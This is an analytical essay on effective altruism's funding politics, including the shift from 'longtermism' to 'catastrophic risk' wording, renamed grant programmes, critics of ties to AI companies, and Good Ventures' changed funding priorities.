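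Campos and Schiff still see problems in the field. They cite criticism of a "near-monoculture" and warn that relying on a few donors leaves the field exposed, as the collapse of FTX showed. They also think it has failed to form alliances with AI ethics researchers, who share many of its goals. But they describe serious disagreements within the field, including over whether Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was harmful. Critics think the grant sped up AI development, while its defenders say OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say over safety.

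In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argues that the movement's principles now matter less than providing "a playground and safety net" for a small, privileged group. He reports that of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants, nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risks and about $150 million (18%) to global health. Coefficient Giving says it directed over $1 billion that year, so the database he used probably leaves some money out. The year he chose also came before Coefficient Giving raised its annual allocation to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion.

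The split of funding between causes can't show that effective altruists are paying their friends. An AI safety grant might go to a university laboratory with no connection to the movement, and most funders of cancer research give to cancer researchers. To test Davis's claim, someone would have to trace recipients' earlier ties to the funder and compare their results with those of applicants it turned down.

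Davis infers a social motive partly because he thinks AI safety fails the movement's own tests. He argues that nobody has a robust technical plan for safe AI, and that the problem can't be neglected when Anthropic is worth around $1.5 trillion. But a company's value doesn't measure what anyone spends on safety. If Davis is right that safety research is unlikely to succeed, funders must rely more on astronomical stakes to justify it, because the case based on people alive today depends on a reasonable chance of making a difference.

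### Too close to the companies

Some people who share effective altruism's fear of AI think the movement can no longer confront the AI industry. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement's ties to AI companies are too strong and that it is too willing to let machines inherit the future. Williams wants "humanists" to take the lead.

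Many of the ties are documented. By 2023, according to Politico, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy employee, sat on its board. Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once roomed with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Moskovitz said that any profit from his investment would go to his philanthropy, and Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Earlier, according to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, the Singularity Institute's main donor, who became DeepMind's first investor.

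It is harder to show that these ties changed anyone's decisions. Campos and Schiff warn that the ties might stop funders from supporting work that companies would find too hostile, but give no example of a grant refused for that reason. Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents.

Torres (2026) makes a similar charge in much stronger terms. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warns that the company's share listing will bring the movement billions of dollars. Torres also blames effective altruism for Bankman-Fried, whom MacAskill encouraged to earn money to give away. That advice began as a way to fund causes such as global health, so Bankman-Fried's career is weak evidence about the effects of longtermism.

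AI Frontiers, which published Williams's article, lists among its subjects longtermism, AI welfare, and "successionism", the view that it could be good for machines to replace humanity. Longtermist value theory connects these subjects if digital minds can have lives worth living. Suppose that keeping people in charge gives a 90% chance of 10¹⁶ future human lives, while a handover ends humanity but gives a 50% chance of 10²⁵ happy digital lives. Someone who counts only humans will reject the handover, but a total utilitarian who counts digital lives equally will value it at 5 × 10²⁴ lives, over 500 million times as much as keeping people in charge.

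In the same magazine, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe of blissful machines. But many longtermists give weight to other moral views, and Bostrom used the same kind of arithmetic to argue against haste. A longtermist who thinks machines might inherit the future therefore has a very strong reason to find out, before any handover, whether those machines are conscious and would live well. Commercial competition, or a wish to enjoy the technology before dying, would better explain a hurried handover.

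### The Trump administration's attacks

The Trump administration attacks effective altruism for the opposite reason, that it obstructs the industry. The Fortune article *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes a campaign by officials that September. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to pressure the military, and Under Secretary Emil Michael called its ideology "dangerous".

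The quotations are public, but the motive is Fortune's interpretation. Nolan and Forlini think opponents of regulation are attacking the movement to discredit wider fears about AI before those fears lead to new laws. They cite the administration's worries about falling behind China and about a drop in AI-related shares.

If that was the aim, it does not seem to have worked. The article cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Few of them have probably read Bostrom, and they don't need to count future generations to worry about their own lives.

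## The move from longtermism to catastrophic risk and what it changed

In 2022, several people in effective altruism were asking why anyone recruiting people to prevent an AI catastrophe would start with an argument about future generations.

### Leading with the danger

Neel Nanda's essay *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* argued that pitches for effective altruism (EA) should focus on existential risk (x-risk). In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2052. If that was right, AI might kill any reader under about 50 and everyone they knew. Yet effective altruists often introduced the subject by asking whether people in the year 30,000 matter as much as people today. Alexander wanted sceptics to debate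 whether the danger was real and close, and he thought the philosophical question distracted them from that more important one.

He also thought that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists rarely disagree about what to do. The exceptions he could think of were projects that raise economic growth by 0.01% a year for centuries, and slow work on changing a civilisation's values. To find another, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and removing a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, someone who ignores later generations would value each option at 100 million lives, while a longtermist would much prefer to remove the risk of war.

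Alexander doubted that such choices come up in practice. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 present lives. GiveWell's charities could save that many for $30 million, and he thought the same money could reduce the risk by much more than one in a million. If it reduced the risk by only about one in a million, it would do about as much good as bednets, so his claim that the two views agree depends on accepting the more hopeful estimates of what the money achieves.

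MacAskill replied that summer, as his book *What We Owe the Future* was coming out. He agreed that catastrophic risk matters enormously even to someone who cares only about the next 20 years. But he was nervous about recruiting people to a means instead of a goal. Campaigners who tell people to eat less meat for their health may find them eating less beef and more chicken, which is worse for animals because a chicken provides so much less meat. He saw three ways in which "holy shit, x-risk" could similarly go wrong:

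- The recruits might ignore other threats to the long-run future, such as a well-controlled AI that locks in bad values.
- They might decide that AI's benefits to people alive today outweigh a small risk, and try to speed it up.
- If AI progress slowed and the danger receded, they might drift away instead of looking for the next best way to help future generations.

By then, Claire Zabel had written the memo that most influenced what followed. She led the Open Philanthropy team that funded recruitment into longtermist work. She circulated the memo before a retreat in July 2022 and published it the following June as *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023). In it, she argued that neither effective altruism nor longtermism was still a "crux" for working on existential risk. A crux is a belief that would change someone's decision if it turned out to be false.

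Zabel described how people like her first took up effective altruism, then encountered arguments about the far future, and only then came to focus on existential risk. By 2022 many of them were mainly worried about dangerous technology arriving soon. She asked what they would do if they woke up without their memories and learned of the danger. She doubted that they would invent effective altruism and longtermism as the best way to recruit others, and thought they would instead try to convince people that the risks were large and close.

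Zabel did not think the old approach had always been a mistake. Existential risks had once seemed less likely to happen soon, or at all, so the case for prioritising them was more likely to have depended on longtermism. Since then AI had advanced, more credible people had made the case for concern, and the response to COVID-19 had shown that respected institutions could handle a disaster badly. Her account suggests that some of the field's early members needed the argument about future generations at first but later no longer did.

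Her evidence on recruitment was weaker. She knew of relatively few people working full-time on AI or pandemic risk who had come in through the "existential risk" message alone. That could mean the message doesn't work or that hardly anyone had tried it. She asked for experiments and a "medium-sized reallocation" over a few years, and wanted to keep recruiting through effective altruism too. She also warned that the goals of effective altruists and of recruits who cared only about survival could diverge. If the welfare of digital minds turned out to matter more than preventing AI takeover, for example, those recruits would be less useful to an effective altruist.

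A forum user called OllieBase asked what would have happened if effective altruists had settled on a simpler pitch in the early 2010s, which would then have been about giving to very effective charities. They might have taken much longer to notice existential risk. OllieBase thought it was worth disagreeing publicly because people who hope for grants have a reason not to contradict a funder.

Others still think longtermism is a crux. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, a later essay on the EA Forum, supported Zabel's view, and Thornley replied that future people do affect the choice. In the more optimistic of his calculations with Shulman, reducing existential risk saves a present life for about $9,000, while spending the same amount on malaria would save about two. Another commenter got $325 per life by assuming that $26 billion, the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's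 money, would lower the risk by one percentage point. Thornley admitted that there was little evidence for estimating how much the spending would lower the risk.

### The new names

Within about a year of Zabel's post, the word "longtermism" had disappeared from several of the places where donors and applicants were most likely to see it.

| When | Old name | New name | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
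| Probably 2023 | Longtermism (Open Philanthropy's portfolio) | Global Catastrophic Risks | The risks could also threaten many people in the near future |
| By November 2023 | Creating a better future (Giving What We Can's cause area) | Reducing global catastrophic risks | Donors can support the same work for different reasons |
| November 2023 | Longtermism Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund | Accompanied Longview's takeover of the fund's communications |
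| 2025 | Potential Risks from Advanced AI (Open Philanthropy's programme) | Navigating Transformative AI | Covers the benefits of AI as well, and corrects the idea that the funder opposes it |

Open Philanthropy also made the first change because "Global Catastrophic Risks" paired better with "Global Health and Wellbeing". Zabel's own team, formerly "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", became "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

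Giving What We Can stopped writing the Longtermism Fund's public updates so that it could judge the fund more impartially, according to its *Emerging Challenges Fund* page. This explains the handover but not why Longview chose a name without "longtermism" in it. The page still described the renamed fund as working to "safeguard the long-term future of humanity". A later version, *Longview Philanthropy*, refers instead to "global security risks from emerging technologies".

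In 2025, about two years after putting "risks" into the name of the portfolio, Open Philanthropy took the word out of the name of its AI programme. It said that its views on losing control of AI had not changed, that it still found extinction by that route "scarily plausible", and that reducing risk would remain the vast majority of its grantmaking. It was also potentially interested in "better futures" work of the kind MacAskill proposes, and the new name is broad enough to include longtermist projects that "catastrophic risk" leaves out.

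The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in 2026, which looks like another step away from longtermism, though the old fund's managers gave other reasons. According to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, they had other work they thought more valuable, and their favourite grants often created legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund. They wanted the new team to earn its own reputation under its own name. The old fund had a broadly longtermist remit but had mostly supported work on AI risk for several years, so its grants had mostly shifted before the name changed. Of its last $3.7 million, about $2.8 million was to go to existing applicants and longtermist projects.

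### Rival explanations

In November 2023 Barnes pointed out the pattern on the EA Forum and guessed that worries about public relations explained almost all of it. He wrote that effective altruists had gone from enthusiastically promoting longtermism to "essentially disowning the word", and had hardly admitted the change.

Alexander published his essay and Zabel wrote her memo before FTX collapsed in November 2022. The scandal can't have prompted their arguments, though it may well have made organisations more willing to act on them.

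Zabel told Barnes that public relations was not her main reason, and cited the date of her draft. She thought that people doing outreach were really focused on AI or catastrophic risk and had kept using less accurate terms out of habit. Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, also denied that its new cause area was about public relations. He finds longtermism very compelling and was disappointed to see people move away from it. Zabel's draft is better evidence than either denial because she wrote it before there was a scandal to distance herself from.

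If organisations did change their language to be more popular, they had little research to guide them. David Moss of Rethink Priorities knew of no study that directly tested whether the new language worked better, and said such tests often have surprising results. In the earlier research that MacAskill described to Alexander, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" were the two most popular terms, ahead of "existential risk". These results support the new name of Open Philanthropy's portfolio but give no reason to avoid talking about the long term.

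Expectations that advanced AI would arrive sooner explain more of the substance of the move. In notes added to the memo in 2023, Zabel wrote that AI's visible progress now seemed to her a stronger reason than all the others she had listed. She told Barnes that shorter timelines had substantially moved her towards talking about catastrophic risk. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed, so the dates of the renamings can't show whether the collapse or shorter timelines prompted them. The later shift at 80,000 Hours supports the timelines explanation, since its staff justified it by the chance of AGI within a few years.

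The move to catastrophic-risk language also fits a wish for a wider coalition. A forum user called Vanessa, who works on technical AI safety and is not a longtermist, objected that calling the new language "PR" implied that everyone doing the real work was a longtermist and the language was for the public. She expected more non-longtermists to join her in the field. Townsend explained that Giving What We Can wanted one category for both donors who hope to protect future generations and donors who think a catastrophe in the next few decades is the greatest threat to people alive today. The second group grows as transformative AI comes to seem closer.

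Worry about fanaticism is the explanation with the least support in what people wrote at the time. Zabel suspected that some recruits found longtermism too philosophical, but that is different from objecting that it relies on tiny probabilities. MacAskill came closest to expressing the worry when he preferred to promote ordinary longtermism instead of the strong version. He was more confident in the weaker claim and thought the two recommend the same actions most of the time. His choice may have protected longtermism from some of the philosophers' objections, but it doesn't explain why others stopped using the word.

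The renamings may have more than one cause. Forecasts and coalition-building explain the argument for the change, and concern about reputation may explain why several organisations adopted that argument so quickly after the scandal.

### The gap between 99% and 100%

Barnes's more serious objection, beyond insincerity, was that the phrase "global catastrophic risk" covers both a disaster that kills everyone and one that kills 99% of people. That difference matters enormously to a longtermist if the survivors can rebuild. The phrase also doesn't distinguish between a humanity that survives and achieves 1% of its potential and one that achieves 99%.

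The difference could decide which of two projects gets a grant if one lowers the chance of a pandemic that kills 99% of people by one in 10,000, and the other lowers the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone by one in 100,000.

| What counts | Preventing the 99% pandemic | Preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive today | 792,000 lives | 80,000 lives |
| 10¹⁶ future lives, if survivors have a 1% chance of never recovering | 10 billion | 100 billion |
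| 10¹⁶ future lives, if they have a 50% chance of never recovering | 500 billion | 100 billion |

*Invented figures. The last two rows leave out the present lives, which are too few to affect the comparison.*

Someone who counts only the living should choose the first project, while a longtermist should choose the second unless the survivors have at least a 10% chance of never recovering. Two of Barnes's readers disagreed about how likely that is. One, titotal, could not see why survivors who can still learn to read would fail to rebuild. Pablo replied that a few thousand people would be vulnerable to new dangers for a long time, and the risks would add up until the population recovered.

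With the new label, Open Philanthropy's staff also adopted a new question. According to its glossary, they often ask how much a grant reduces the chance of an event that "endangers billions of people". Applied literally, this criterion favours the first project in the table, while the long-run standard in the 2018 budget plan usually favours the second. But the old standard seems to be still in use. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* reports a remark by Max Nadeau, who worked on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy. He said that support for work on catastrophic risk doesn't depend on longtermism, but that longtermism is clearly important to how the funder ranks existential risks against lesser catastrophes.

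Barnes also worried about honesty, and thought that people who recruit others for one reason while hoping they will act on another should say so. If longtermism turned out to be false, someone who had adopted it while searching for the best way to help might switch to global health, while someone who had heard only about catastrophes would probably carry on. A commenter called Arepo thought the earlier language was worse, arguing that it is misleading to tell people AI might kill everyone they know if the speaker takes seriously only disasters that leave almost nobody alive.

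### Recruitment and grants

Zabel's team reorganised how it funded recruitment. In 2021 it had invited applications for outreach projects. Rose and Bergal explained that it later replaced that invitation with two programmes. One was for building capacity to deal with risks from transformative AI, and the other was for a mixture of subjects that included effective altruism, catastrophic risks and biosecurity. People running a course about AI risk that never mentioned effective altruism now had an obvious place to apply, which is close to what Zabel had wanted.

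The move had no documented effect on how the team divided its money. When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it split the programme's work between two funds, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving said that the team's members, structure and areas of work had not changed, and that it had always supported both AI projects and the effective altruism community. It said it would continue to fund groups such as the Centre for Effective Altruism.

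Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) announced an expansion of its work on catastrophic risks, but attributed this to changes in leadership and a chaotic economy. Open Philanthropy's spending on AI has grown enormously since it dropped the "longtermism" label, for reasons that would have applied under either name.

The Emerging Challenges Fund is the best test of whether a new name changes what gets funded, because people examined its grants both before and after it was renamed. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, wrote that the renaming did "not represent a material change to the fund's grantmaking". He was not neutral, since his organisation had helped to start the fund. His time was also limited, as he and a colleague had only about ten working days between them for each evaluation. But the rest of the record supports his conclusion.

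*Announcing the Longtermism Fund*, published in 2022, listed two tests for choosing organisations. Either most donors interested in longtermism had to be able to understand the case for the grant, or the organisation had to be likely to benefit from having many donors. These tests ruled out obscure projects, whatever the moral reasons for funding them. The four organisations named as likely recipients worked on pandemics, nuclear weapons or AI, and a donor who cared only about the present could have supported any of them. The fund was later renamed, and its 2024 report shows that the nuclear group, the Council on Strategic Risks, received $210,000. The largest item that year was $733,000 for six European organisations working on the EU's AI Act.

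In 2022 the fund also aimed to promote and improve "key longtermist ideas". Longview Philanthropy's current description omits that aim and says the fund focuses on catastrophic risks from emerging technology. Nothing shows that the fund turned down a project because of this change. Townsend warned that many of its grants were "highly fungible" anyway, meaning that another funder would otherwise have paid for the same work.

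The gap between label and grants was even clearer in Giving What We Can's own new fund, the Risks and Resilience Fund. Townsend planned to give half of its budget to the Emerging Challenges Fund and half to the Long-Term Future Fund, which still existed to support longtermist projects. Donors attracted by the new language were therefore still partly funding longtermist work. Townsend had told Barnes that the cause area could include grants that made sense only to a longtermist.

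Longview seems to describe its work differently to different donors. Its public fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $690 each. People who give more than $100,000 can also use its private funds, one of which supports work on digital sentience. The manager of that fund told a critic that his goal was to make "the long-term future go well" if humanity avoids an AI takeover.

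### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In June 2024 Good Ventures, which funds Open Philanthropy, said it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole programme. Good Ventures said it had expanded too quickly and wanted to support fewer strategies, which its leaders believed in and had time for. Open Philanthropy's staff did not make the decision.

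Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it would not fund. In the discussion under Open Philanthropy's *An update from Good Ventures*, one commenter named wild animal welfare, the welfare of shrimp and other invertebrates, digital minds and possibly gene editing. Berger mentioned only digital minds, as an example of a new area his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. In *Has your organisation lost funding*, Rethink Priorities confirmed that it had lost funding for work on invertebrates and wild animals, and speculatively estimated that it had also lost significant funding for work on digital sentience.

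This is the best-documented change in grants from the period, and longtermism explains little of it, since some of the dropped subjects, such as shrimp welfare, concern animals that are suffering now. The dropped subjects all seem strange to most people, and none had convinced the donors. Moskovitz said he had long considered whether insects deserved money and attention that could go to chickens, cows and pigs, and nobody had persuaded him yet. He said his energy, attention and political influence were "more finite than capital", and he wanted to devote more of them to AI safety.

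Many commenters assumed that Moskovitz was protecting his reputation. He had at first agreed with someone who mentioned both reputation and "weirdness", but took the remark back because readers noticed only the part about reputation. He said that digital minds were within his circle of moral concern and that he hoped another donor would pay for the research.

The withdrawal also affected some AI safety work. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, complained that Lightcone could no longer receive grants through Open Philanthropy even for work on AI risk. He called the policy a blacklist of particular methods and associations. Moskovitz replied that he could not know every grantee and no longer wanted to be responsible for that community, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value). This means he had stopped maximising expected value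 with at least part of his money. He gave responsibility as his reason and did not mention long odds or the size of the future.

Much of this has since reversed. In October 2025 Berger reported that Good Ventures would again consider grants for digital minds, as well as some for "macrostrategy", the study of humanity's largest choices. Other donors had already offered funding for digital minds. In *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, zdgroff (2025) announced a consortium of Longview, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures, and noted that 22 of the 123 pages in Anthropic's report on Claude 4 dealt with whether the model might matter morally. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* invited another round of applications in 2026. Moskovitz is even helping to fund the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka started, which expects to distribute $15–25 million.

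### Transformative AI in the health budget

Coefficient Giving's clearest new spending without a longtermist rationale came from outside its work on catastrophic risk. In June 2026, *Coefficient Giving RFP* (Mousa, 2026) invited proposals on global health and wellbeing in a world transformed by AI. The organisation expected to spend $10–30 million. It excluded work mainly about extinction and other catastrophes, which the Navigating Transformative AI Fund covers.

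Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* describes several possible futures. AI might discover cures so quickly that clinical trials and regulators become the main delay, so poor countries would need to build trial sites now. Or it might take over call-centre work and software outsourcing, which would close off a common route out of poverty and shrink the tax revenue that pays for health services. Applicants could propose anything from a short study of drug development to a new organisation costing several million dollars. They still had to answer the usual global health questions, such as how many people the work would help and at what cost.

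These grants depend on the forecast that AI will soon change the world. They would make sense even if no catastrophe were possible and nobody counted people who will live after the next few decades. The same forecast helped make AI a priority for Karnofsky in 2016, when his organisation's health programmes largely assumed that the future would resemble the past.

The sum is small, at 1–3% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year, and the organisation has not said that any of it came from the budget for catastrophic risks. Here the change in language has little to do with the change in spending, because the health team had never called its work longtermist.
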